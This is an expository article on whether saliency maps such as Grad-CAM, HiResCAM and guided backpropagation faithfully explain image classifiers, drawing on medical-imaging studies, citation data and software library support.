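Grad-CAM can only scale a whole feature map or reverse all its signs at once. If a bright patch raises a network's disease score when it is in the lung but lowers the score when it is near the shoulder, averaging the gradients across the image loses that difference.

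For networks that end in a single fully connected layer, there is a proof that the cells of the HiResCAM map are the terms the network adds up to get the class score. Such a layer multiplies each activation in the last feature maps by its own weight and sums the results, so the gradient at each position is that weight. In the example, the HiResCAM cells, 4 and −2, add up to 2, which is the class score apart from a constant, but the two Grad-CAM cells add up to only 1.

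The flaw can't arise in some of the most common networks. ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet average each feature map over all its positions before the fully connected layer, a step called global average pooling. Every position in a feature map then has the same gradient, so a map with gradients of 1 and −0.5 can't occur. Averaging the gradients changes nothing, so Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives the same heatmap as HiResCAM.

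Grad-CAM can go wrong in this way in networks like VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, or when someone applies it to an earlier layer. But the proof for HiResCAM doesn't cover those cases. HiResCAM has a provable advantage only in networks with one fully connected layer and no pooling just before it, and in close relatives of these. In *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, Draelos and Carin (2021) extended the proof to their own network, AxialNet, which scores each slice of a CT scan and averages the scores.

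Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling step from a ResNet and a DenseNet to compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM. They trained both networks on photographs of 20 kinds of objects and measured how far each heatmap was from the locations the network had used. The distance was zero for HiResCAM in every category, which follows from the proof rather than the experiment. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 depending on the category and the network, so the flaw affects its heatmaps of real photographs.

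Yet people tended to prefer the flawed maps. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of heatmaps from the ResNet, and for most categories the workers judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object than the HiResCAM map. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM more focused in 80% of comparisons and HiResCAM in 13%. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly more with human-drawn outlines of the objects, 31.8% against 29.1%. Its averaging seems to spread the highlighted area over more of the object than the network used, making the map more plausible and better at localization but less faithful to the network.

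In medical images, the same flaw can make a good network seem to rely on the wrong part of the body. For two lung abnormalities on CT scans, HiResCAM showed that AxialNet had used the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network.

The proof applies only to the cells of the last feature maps, not to the pixels of the image. Each of these cells depends on a much wider area of the image than the patch it covers, so a hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray could influence a cell that lies over the lung. Draelos and Carin consider it acceptable to stretch the small grid over the image because convolutional networks generally preserve the spatial arrangement. This is a reasonable approximation, but their proof doesn't cover it.

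### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. The methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients, a smoothed version of each, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. Julius Adebayo, lead author on the 2018 sanity checks, was one of the researchers, and *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2021.

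One collection had 10,675 X-rays, some with outlines of a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The other had 14,863 X-rays, some with boxes around areas of pneumonia. Arun and colleagues trained two standard networks, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, to detect each disease, and judged the maps by four criteria:

- localization, or how well the map matched the outlines or boxes
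- sensitivity to the weights, which they tested with cascading randomization
- repeatability, or how similar the maps were for two separately trained copies of Inception v3
- reproducibility, or how similar the maps were for Inception v3 and DenseNet-121

For localization, they treated each pixel's score as a guess about whether the pixel lay inside the marked area. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are inside the marked area, and recall is the share of that area that is highlighted. Both depend on the cutoff score for highlighting, so they computed the area under the precision-recall curve across all cutoffs. A perfect map would score 1.

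They compared the saliency maps with two other ways of finding disease. One was a network trained on the experts' markings, U-Net for pneumothorax and RetinaNet for pneumonia. The other was an average mask of all the markings in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient regardless of the X-ray.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net or RetinaNet | 0.404 | 0.596 |
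| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

As expected, U-Net and RetinaNet did better, since they had learned from the markings and the classifiers had seen only a label for each image. The comparison with the average mask, a fixed picture of where the disease usually appears, is more damaging to the saliency methods. XRAI was the only one to beat the mask on either dataset. Grad-CAM was statistically no different from it on pneumothorax and did worse on pneumonia, so a doctor looking for the disease would have done about as well with the mask. Arun and colleagues recommended that anyone who wants to locate disease should train a network to do that.

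The averaging flaw doesn't explain these results, because Inception v3, like its predecessor GoogLeNet, ends in global average pooling, and Arun and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer. The coarse grid of only 10 by 10 cells is a likelier cause. The network may also have relied on other parts of the image.

The tests of repeatability and reproducibility are harder to interpret. Grad-CAM's maps for pneumothorax fell short of a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.5, the minimum set by Arun and colleagues, while two separately trained U-Nets reached 0.976. For pneumonia, Grad-CAM met the minimum on both criteria. But if two networks detect pneumothorax from different features, faithful maps should differ, and Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations need not agree. A method can also be repeatable because its maps depend little on the network. XRAI was the most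 repeatable of the eight methods, and it failed the randomization test on both datasets.

### Why guided backpropagation passed

Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were the only methods to pass that randomization test on both datasets. This reverses the 2018 result for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, largely because of what Arun and colleagues counted as a pass.

They set a separate threshold for each method. They took 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network, each pair showing two different X-rays, and averaged the SSIM of the pairs. A method passed if the maps for the same X-ray before and after randomization were less similar than that. The numbers for pneumothorax show what this does:

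| Method | SSIM after full randomization | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | Failed |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | Passed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | Passed |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | Failed |

Plain gradients failed even though their maps changed the most, with the lowest similarity of all eight methods. Their threshold was very low because the maps are so noisy that even two different patients' maps have little in common. Guided Grad-CAM's maps changed much less, but its threshold was much higher. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM passed by 0.004 and 0.005, while scores varied by roughly 0.1 from image to image.

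A single threshold for all methods would not have been fair either, because noisy maps do better on SSIM than smooth ones. At a common threshold of 0.3, Grad-CAM would have failed on both datasets. The margins were wider on the pneumonia images, where guided backpropagation scored 0.234 against a threshold of 0.299, so rounding does not explain its pass there.

However, guided backpropagation stayed above its threshold until the last step, when Arun and colleagues randomized the layer closest to the image. That fits Nie and colleagues' finding that its maps depend mainly on the early filters. Arun and colleagues described this as a limitation of the method. They also found that its maps located pneumonia no better with a trained network than with random weights. Grad-CAM's maps located it significantly better with the trained network, so its pass is supported by more than the threshold result.

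Research on bone X-rays shows that these verdicts can be unstable. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) applied the same four criteria to six methods, using X-rays of arms, shoulders and hands. Five methods, including Grad-CAM, passed the test of sensitivity to the weights. In an earlier conference abstract on the same project, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2023), only three methods passed, and Grad-CAM was not one of them. The verdict changed for four of the six methods between the two publications.

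The localization results agreed more closely with those on chest X-rays. Three specialist radiologists drew boxes around fractures, arthritis, metal implants and other abnormalities in 638 test images. The area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.438 to 0.590 for the saliency methods and averaged 0.816 for the radiologists. None of the six methods met all four criteria.

### Grad-CAM against radiologists

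A low score means little if experts also disagree about where a disease begins and ends. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared saliency maps with a human benchmark. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of findings on a test set of 668 chest X-rays. For the benchmark, three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* announced the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022.

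Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods and found that Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally localized best. They measured how much each highlighted area overlapped with the reference outline and how often the map's highest point fell inside it (the hit rate). Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was 26.6% worse than the benchmark radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. These figures come from a late version of the preprint. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, a news report on the published paper, gives an average gap of 24%.

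Results for individual findings varied widely around the average. For lung lesions, which are often small, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists'. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% better, and Grad-CAM also beat the radiologists on collapsed lung tissue. Both advantages disappeared when Saporta and colleagues used the hit rate instead of overlap. In general, Grad-CAM did worse on small findings and on those with long or irregular shapes, as expected from a coarse grid stretched over a large image.

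Several choices in the design favored the saliency maps. Saporta and colleagues combined 30 networks for each set of maps, and maps from a single network had worse overlap for all ten findings. The main comparison also left out X-rays on which the network had missed the finding. Turning each heatmap into an outline required a cutoff, but a cutoff tuned for the best overlap gave similar results, so the gap doesn't seem to come from a poor cutoff.

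The clearest mismatch concerned support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the highest point of the heatmap fell on the device only 35.7% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists. A hospital could therefore have a very accurate network whose heatmaps usually point to the wrong place.

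### When a faithful map should miss the disease

None of these localization scores shows that Grad-CAM is unfaithful. Saporta and colleagues warn that an unfaithful map could lead people to reject a good network, which they call the "nightmare scenario". But a map can also miss the disease because it faithfully shows the network relying on a shortcut.

Arun and colleagues give a realistic example. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a network can identify many cases from the tube, much of which lies outside the outlined area. A map that highlights the tube would score lower on localization even though it correctly shows what the network relies on.

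A map that highlights something outside the lesion can be more useful than one that covers the lesion. Draelos and Carin describe how Zech and colleagues used class activation mapping, the method that Grad-CAM generalizes, to examine a network that predicted pneumonia. The maps helped them find that the network was using metal tokens and other traces of the hospital where each X-ray was taken. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an area under the ROC curve of 0.861.

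In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumor on MRI and applied Grad-CAM to its last stage. The network classified 94.9% of the pituitary tumors correctly, but the peak of the heatmap fell inside the tumor in only 7.1% of them. The flaw in Grad-CAM's averaging cannot explain this mismatch. Earlier research had shown that a network can predict the tumor type in this dataset from the surrounding anatomy and from the choice of slice. The maps may therefore be showing a shortcut that the network really uses, although Akter and colleagues say their results don't establish this.

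They also tried to improve the maps by rewarding the network during training when its Grad-CAM map moved with the image after a flip or crop. Across the three tumor types, the share of peaks inside the tumor rose from 27.2% to 36.0%. They had to measure something other than overlap to find out whether the maps had also become more faithful.

### Deletion and insertion tests

The deletion test removes the parts of an image that a map ranks highest, one after another, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop quickly, so a small area under the confidence curve is good. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a faithful map should make confidence rise quickly, and a large area is good.

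Suppose a network gives an image of four patches a 0.9 probability of cancer. If the map ranks the decisive patch first, removing the patches in ranked order might take the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for an area under the probability curve of 0.25. If the map ranks the decisive patch third, the probability might go from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, for an area of 0.60.

By these measures, Akter and colleagues' new training did not clearly improve the maps. The insertion score rose from 0.73 to 0.78, which is better, but the deletion score also rose, from 0.36 to 0.41, which is worse. A related measure that removes whole regions stayed at 0.57. The differences are small compared with the variation between test runs. The scores also come from two different networks, which may react differently to missing pixels regardless of the maps. The safest reading is that localization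 improved and that the effect on faithfulness is unknown.

Another difficulty with deletion tests is that something must replace the removed pixels. A black square in the middle of an MRI scan is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to the square rather than to the missing tissue. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and, in each layer, uses a mechanism called attention to let every patch draw information from all the others.

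The maps were tested by removing patches in four ways: turning them black, turning them white, filling them with the darkest value in the scan, and attention masking, which makes the network ignore a patch. With black patches, the deletion scores (lower is better) for all the methods lay between 0.346 and 0.358, and removing patches in random order gave 0.355, so the test barely distinguished the saliency maps from a random ordering. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random order 0.512, so the map clearly identified patches that mattered.

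Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. This effect is weak at the top of the ranking, because Grad-CAM and the method closest to it, Gradient Attention Rollout, always scored within about 0.01 of each other. The loss of contrast with random order is more serious, because it means that a poor deletion score may reflect the black squares as much as the map.

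Some of Grad-CAM's advantage also came from an uneven comparison. It makes a separate map for each diagnosis, while simpler attention-based methods make one map for all of them. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, its deletion score worsened to 0.475, which was worse than the scores of the attention-based methods it had beaten.

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) altered chest X-rays so subtly that experts identified fewer than 44.8% of the altered images. Popular saliency methods still did poorly on their measure of how closely changes in the map follow changes in the prediction, so the doubts about saliency maps don't depend entirely on tests that use crude replacements such as black squares.

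### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on transformers

The breast MRI experiment also casts doubt on the advice to replace Grad-CAM with HiResCAM in newer networks. With attention masking, Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM on both deletion (0.336 against 0.417, where lower is better) and insertion (0.637 against 0.583), though the margins of error for insertion overlap slightly. This doesn't contradict Draelos and Carin, whose proof covers only certain convolutional networks. However, the result comes from a single network that classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

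Researchers use HiResCAM on transformers anyway. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) applies HiResCAM and Grad-CAM to a transformer that detects eye disease, at a layer several steps before the final score. It measures the maps' quality by their overlap with the lesions in 49 correctly classified images. Since the proof doesn't cover this network, the overlap scores can't show which method is more faithful.

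The evidence from lung CT scans is weaker than the claims based on it. Panboonyuen (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, applied Grad-CAM to four convolutional networks and one vision transformer trained to recognize lung cancer. In the abstract, Panboonyuen states that Grad-CAM was significantly less faithful on the transformer, but in the results section describes the transformer's maps as the most precise of the five at locating malignant tumors. Both could be true, since a map can be precise and unfaithful, but the paper gives no measurements to show it. It defines scores for localization, loss of confidence after masking, and consistency between training runs, but reports no values for them. Its findings about the maps rest on a visual comparison of ten scans.

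The maps for DenseNet-161, one of the convolutional networks, often highlighted the edges of the scan. Panboonyuen takes this as a sign that the network had learned a shortcut. That interpretation assumes the maps are faithful, yet the paper presents Grad-CAM as unreliable. Panboonyuen could have tested whether the network relied on the edges by masking them and checking whether its confidence fell.

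## Citations before and after the critiques

At least three serious critiques of saliency maps were available by the end of 2020. Adebayo and colleagues posted the sanity checks in October 2018. Arun and colleagues published their chest X-ray tests in 2020, and Draelos and Carin published their critique of Grad-CAM's averaging step that November. There is no sign that Grad-CAM's citations slowed, as they should have if these papers had persuaded most researchers to give it up, though the reason can't be determined from citation totals alone.

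### The totals

OpenAlex is a free index of scholarly papers and their citations. Two copies of its data, stored on other websites 14 months apart, give citation totals for Selvaraju and colleagues' 2017 conference paper on Grad-CAM. Another website gives a citation total for Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks paper but doesn't name the index it used.

| Paper | Citations | Date of the stored copy |
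|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, conference version | 14,682 | February 2025 |
| Grad-CAM, conference version | 20,561 | April 2026 |
| *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* | 2,324 | May 2026 |

If the counts are taken at face value, Grad-CAM gained 5,879 citations between the two copies, an increase of 40%. That is about 420 citations a month, compared with an average of about 170 a month from the conference in October 2017 to February 2025. It would also mean that 29% of Grad-CAM's citations in the index arrived more than four years after the averaging critique.

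The dates are uncertain because a website can keep showing a number long after copying it. If the first figure was already six months old in February 2025, the increase took 20 months and the rate falls to about 290 a month, still well above the earlier average. Neither figure can be older than 2022, when OpenAlex started, so both postdate all three critiques and can't show what happened to Grad-CAM's citations in 2018 or 2020.

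Changes in the index itself are harder to rule out. According to OpenAlex's *Counting*, the stored totals for authors, institutions and journals typically trail a live search by well under 1%. If the same holds for single papers, ordinary delays in updating the totals don't explain a 40% rise. But OpenAlex also has an "expansion corpus" of works outside its core collection, and some of its totals include both. A 2019 paper that OpenAlex first indexed in 2025 would look like new growth, even though it cited Grad-CAM before most of the critiques existed.

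Grad-CAM also appeared as a 2016 preprint, a 2017 conference paper and a later article in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*. Where an index keeps separate records, the conference total doesn't include papers that cite only the journal article, so 20,561 probably understates how often researchers cite the method. Adding the journal total would overstate it, because some papers cite both versions. If the index merges two records, the total rises without any new citations.

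None of these problems is likely to change the broad picture, in which Grad-CAM has roughly nine times as many citations as the sanity checks. But the critique is also widely cited. Paper Digest ranks papers by their citations in research papers and patents. In March 2026, it ranked Grad-CAM third at ICCV 2017, the computer-vision conference where it appeared (Paper Digest, *Most Influential ICCV 2017 Paper*, 2026), and the sanity checks tenth at NeurIPS 2018, one of the main machine-learning conferences (Paper Digest, *Certificate of Recognition*, 2026).

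### What a citation can mean

Part of the growth in Grad-CAM's citations comes from the growth of the field. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 papers on explaining AI systems, up to the end of 2022. The number of medical papers among them grew exponentially, with especially large jumps in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The sanity checks appeared in 2018, and the 2021 jump came just after the first medical critiques. In a field growing this way, a method's citations can rise even as the share of papers using it falls. If the number of papers doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the share using Grad-CAM drops from 10% to 7%, the number using it still rises from 100 to 140.

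Some of the new citations may be criticisms, but probably not many. Georgia Tech's *Assessing the Role of Negative Citations in Science* (2015) describes research that found that as many as one in 50 citations in a top immunology journal were critical. At that rate, about 120 of Grad-CAM's 5,879 new citations would be criticisms. The rate may well be different in machine learning, where researchers routinely compare a new method with older ones and report where the older ones do worse.

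*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of why papers cite the method, through an audit of papers that apply it to vision transformers. Wall, Wang and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2026, kept about 550 candidates from two collections of conference papers and the journal *IEEE Access*, and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative. Of these, 135 (77%) used it only to make pictures, 23 built the maps into a larger method, for example to help outline an object, and 17 used them for quantitative analysis or evaluation. In this group, then, most citations reflect ordinary use. Because the audit selected papers that apply Grad-CAM, it can't show how many others cite the method only to criticize it.

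Citation counts also miss some users of Grad-CAM. In the audit, 13 of the 175 papers cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM, and 17 cited only a software library. At least 30 papers, or 17%, therefore used the method without adding to the original paper's citation count. Conversely, several papers cited an earlier adaptation of Grad-CAM to transformers without making clear whether they had used it.

Even a proper citation of the original Grad-CAM paper may not tell readers what the researchers computed. A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so researchers have to choose which internal values to use instead, from which layer, and how to weight them. Wall and colleagues estimate that one standard transformer allows well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM. They applied a range of these versions to a photograph of a terrier, and some maps concentrated on the dog, some highlighted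 the background and some were nearly blank. A critique of one version therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another.

Guided backpropagation poses a further problem because Springenberg and colleagues introduced it in a paper that also proposed a network built entirely from convolutional layers. Engineers who replace pooling layers with convolutions cite the same paper as radiologists who make guided backpropagation maps, so the paper's citation count could rise every year even if nobody still used the saliency method.

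Citations of a 2006 paper on ocean biodiversity, published in *Science* by Boris Worm and colleagues, show such a mixture. The paper's press release highlighted a projection that all marine fisheries would have collapsed by 2048, which provoked a long dispute. *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (Branch, 2013) examined 664 papers that cited it. Only 11% referred to the 2048 projection, while 39% referred to the collapse of fisheries in general and 40% to biodiversity and the benefits people get from ecosystems. Most of the citations therefore could not be counted as support for the projection. A similar analysis of the guided backpropagation paper would require reading the sentence in which each paper cites it.

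### The share of users who cite a critique

A better measure than the total is the share of papers using a method that also cite a critique of it, calculated separately for each year. If $U_t$ is the set of papers from year $t$ that use the method and $C$ the set of papers that cite at least one critique, the share is

$$r_t = \frac{|U_t \cap C|}{|U_t|}$$

The vertical bars stand for the number of papers in a set, and $U_t \cap C$ contains the papers that belong to both. The numbers in this example are invented:

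| Year | Papers using the method | Of these, papers citing a critique | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 500 | 25% |

The share of papers using the method that also cite a critique is five times as high in 2025 as in 2019. The number that cite no critique rises from 190 to 1,500, but this count, unlike the share, is affected by the field's growth.

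The right critique to use in the calculation depends on the method. The sanity checks are the obvious choice for guided backpropagation but a poor one for Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM passed them and a paper may cite them to point that out. If 400 of the 500 papers in the last row merely mention that Grad-CAM passed, only 100 acknowledge a weakness, and the share is back to 5%. The critiques by Draelos and Carin, Arun and colleagues, and Saporta and colleagues would be more informative for Grad-CAM, preferably with someone reading what the citing papers say about them.

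The share also misses researchers who read a critique and drop the method, because they no longer appear in either number. If a critique persuaded 300 researchers to switch to another tool and everyone else ignored it, $r_t$ would be zero. The share therefore needs a second measure beside it, such as the method's share of all papers that explain image classifiers. Citing a critique is also not a correction in itself, since a paper can mention the averaging flaw in one sentence and present an untested Grad-CAM map as proof in the next.

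Much of the necessary data is already in OpenAlex, which can group search results by publication year. A researcher could calculate, for each year, the share of papers citing Grad-CAM that also cite a critique. A 2019 paper indexed in 2025 would still be counted under 2019. This share would measure citation rather than use, so someone would need to read a sample of papers to find out how much the papers that cite Grad-CAM differ from those that use it.

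Jacovi's collection, XAI-Scholar, is another possible source. It includes each paper's year, references and citations, which is enough to calculate the share up to 2022, though Jacovi didn't report it. But it would miss many of the users who matter most here. Jacovi found 3,101 of the papers by searching titles and abstracts for at least two terms from a list that includes "saliency" and "explainability", and added the rest from curated lists and by following citations. A paper on a new pneumonia detector that shows one Grad-CAM figure and doesn't mention explanations in its abstract would probably not be in it. Jacovi warns that the collection favors computer science, influential papers and papers that describe themselves as research on explanation. People who write such papers are also the most likely to know the critiques, so a share calculated from the collection would probably be too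 high for the field as a whole.

The data are also somewhat noisy. For example, a list of the psychology papers that computer scientists cite most includes "When Explanations Lie: Why Many Modified BP Attributions Fail", a critique of saliency methods that modify backpropagation.

Jacovi listed the computer science papers that computer scientists working on explanations cited most often. Grad-CAM and the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues each received 0.6% of these citations. Eight of the top ten papers introduced or developed a method, and none was a critique of saliency maps. Medical papers on explaining AI cited computer science papers far more than computer science papers cited them. This imbalance may have slowed the spread of the medical critiques, some of which appeared in radiology journals.

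No published study appears to have measured the share of Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation users who cite a critique. Wall and colleagues' audit of vision transformer papers comes closest. They recorded what each of the 175 papers cited for its use of Grad-CAM, and 101 (58%) cited only the original paper or variants designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 (15%) justified applying the method to a transformer or explicitly relied on earlier work that did. Another 18 cited such work without stating that they had followed it. They didn't record whether the papers cited critiques of Grad-CAM's faithfulness, so any of the 101 may have discussed those critiques at length.

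Technical repairs had little influence in this group of papers. Wall and colleagues identified 13 distinct ways of adapting Grad-CAM to transformers and found that nine had not been adopted by any other paper in the group. They also found that the number of papers applying Grad-CAM to transformers peaked in 2024, but they advise caution about the apparent decline because the data for 2026 were incomplete. They suggest that researchers may be moving to methods made for transformers. Such a move need not be a response to the critiques.

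The citation totals give a rough upper limit on how many papers cite both Grad-CAM and the sanity checks, the best-known test of saliency maps. If all 2,324 papers that cite the sanity checks also cited the Grad-CAM conference paper, they would make up 11% of its 20,561 citations. At least 89% of the papers that cite Grad-CAM therefore don't cite the sanity checks, if the two totals cover about the same literature. The real overlap is probably smaller, because many papers that cite the sanity checks deal with other methods. Since Grad-CAM passed the checks, leaving them out is often harmless.

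### Rebuttals in other sciences

Critiques also get little attention outside machine learning. In 2011, Jeannette Banobi and colleagues at the University of Washington published a study of seven widely cited papers in fisheries ecology and 24 rebuttals by other researchers. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011) reports 2,982 citations for the seven originals and 323 for all the rebuttals combined, an average of 426 per original and about 13 per rebuttal. The originals had been out longer, but even per year they were cited 17 times as often.

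The same calculation for Grad-CAM and the sanity checks gives a ratio of about eight to one, so the critique of saliency maps has been cited relatively more often than the typical fisheries rebuttal. The comparison is loose, since Adebayo and colleagues were not rebutting Grad-CAM. Researchers also cite the sanity checks to run the tests on something new, while few people have a reason to cite a rebuttal except to discuss the dispute.

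The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On* (2011) calls the fisheries analysis interesting but small, and notes that all seven originals had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. Papers in those journals attract many routine citations, so the ratio may be lower for less famous work. A low citation count for a rebuttal also doesn't prove that nobody learned from it, because scientists who accepted the criticism may have stopped citing the original without citing the rebuttal. The share of users who cite a critique misses these scientists too.

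The closest substitute for the missing Grad-CAM figure comes from psychology and economics. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared papers from leading journals whose results other teams had tried to reproduce. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded, and the difference didn't change after the failure became public. Only 12% of the later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure. This percentage is a version of $r_t$ pooled over all years, with the advantage that it records whether the citing paper mentions the problem.

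The analysis drew on 80 replication studies. Times Higher Education reports an average difference of 16 citations a year between papers that failed to replicate and papers that replicated. For *Nature* and *Science* the difference was 38 to 44 a year, but that range comes from eight papers that failed and 13 that succeeded, so one or two very popular papers could account for much of it. *A New Replication Crisis*, UC San Diego's own announcement of the study, puts the overall gap at 153 citations per paper.

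Not all research finds that papers which fail to replicate get more citations. A 2020 analysis quoted in Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* found that they circulate as quickly as papers that replicate. Both results suggest that scientists cite discredited work about as readily as sound work, which is what matters for saliency maps.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to results they find interesting, which would help explain why shaky findings get into good journals and then attract attention. Something similar may help Grad-CAM. Online workers tended to see its maps as more focused than HiResCAM's, so a researcher choosing a figure for a paper has a reason to prefer Grad-CAM that is unrelated to its accuracy.

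Citing Grad-CAM is only partly like citing a study that failed to replicate. A psychologist who cites such a study usually relies on its result being true, whereas a researcher who cites Grad-CAM relies on a tool that the averaging flaw affects only in some networks. A paper that applies Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet could omit that critique without weakening its argument, but a paper that uses Grad-CAM to show that VGG-16 relies on a tumor would need to address it.

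## Support in software libraries

Most people who publish saliency maps make them with a software library instead of writing their own code. If a library's maintainers removed a failed method or attached a warning to it, they could reach many users who have never read a critique. The developers of Captum, one of the most popular libraries, instead added a failed method, guided backpropagation, 17 months after the sanity checks appeared.

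### Which libraries offer the methods

Captum is Facebook's collection of explanation methods for the neural network framework PyTorch. Its first release, in October 2019, included plain gradients and integrated gradients. ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* lists guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM among the new methods in version 0.2.0, which piwheels' *captum* dates to March 5, 2020. All three are still in version 0.9.0, from April 2026.

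Captum's developers knew about the sanity checks paper. Captum's front page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, cites it as the source for NoiseTunnel, a tool that combines the maps for several noisy copies of an image. NoiseTunnel was already in the first release, so the developers had probably seen the paper before they added guided backpropagation. But for guided backpropagation, the front page cites only Springenberg and colleagues.

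Jacob Gildenblat's pytorch-grad-cam is older than Captum. Gitpedia's *Pytorch grad cam* dates the project to 2017, before the sanity checks. The project's current front page, grad-cam's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, has code for all three methods.

| Library | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | Guided Grad-CAM | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Since March 2020 | Since March 2020 | Since March 2020 | 0.9.0, April 2026 |
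| pytorch-grad-cam | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.5.7, 2026 |
| tf-explain | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | 0.3.1, 2021 or 2022 |

Gildenblat and the other contributors responded to the criticism of Grad-CAM's averaging step by adding HiResCAM, which they accurately described as provably faithful "for certain models", citing Draelos and Carin. However, their description of Grad-CAM doesn't mention the averaging flaw. They don't cite Adebayo and colleagues, and their section on guided backpropagation provides code without a warning about the method.

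Captum has no method called HiResCAM, but its users can also make a HiResCAM map. They can use Layer Gradient X Activation, which multiplies each activation by its gradient, and then sum the results over all the feature maps. Captum has had this method since October 2019, before it had Grad-CAM and a year before Draelos and Carin published their critique.

The choice is narrower for TensorFlow, the other major framework. tf-explain offers Grad-CAM and six other methods, but not guided backpropagation. Its developers started the project in July 2019, according to ecosyste.ms' *Interpretability Methods for tf.keras models with Tensorflow 2.x*, so they could have left it out because of the sanity checks. But they give no reason, and limited time would explain the omission equally well. ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of tf-explain* shows no new version for more than four years.

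Three days after the project started, its maintainer published a code snippet titled *Guided Backpropagation at inference time with Tensorflow 2* (Meudec, 2019). The snippet applies the guided rule to the gradients at a single convolutional layer. True guided backpropagation applies the rule at every ReLU down to the pixels, so the sanity checks result for that method doesn't automatically carry over to the snippet.

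A second TensorFlow toolkit, tf-keras-vis, has had 30 releases. Its keywords on ecosyste.ms include Grad-CAM, two Grad-CAM variants and saliency maps, but not guided backpropagation. Its code was last changed around early 2025.

*Gradcam guided*, part of the documentation for the medical imaging library AUCMEDI, describes a Guided Grad-CAM tool and credits an implementation from July 2020. AUCMEDI's developers therefore adopted the method at least 21 months after Adebayo and colleagues reported that it had failed.

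### What the warnings are about

Captum's warnings about guided backpropagation concern programming. In the source code, the developers tell users to build every ReLU as a module, a separate component of the network, because the software can't modify ReLUs written as ordinary function calls. When someone runs the method, Captum also displays a message about the temporary hooks it places on the ReLUs to intercept the gradients. The developers could add a sentence about the sanity checks in either place.

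If a user ignores the advice about modules and writes every ReLU as a function call, the software finds nothing to modify and returns the plain gradient map, which passed the sanity checks. The documentation warns against this mistake but not against producing the modified map, which failed the checks.

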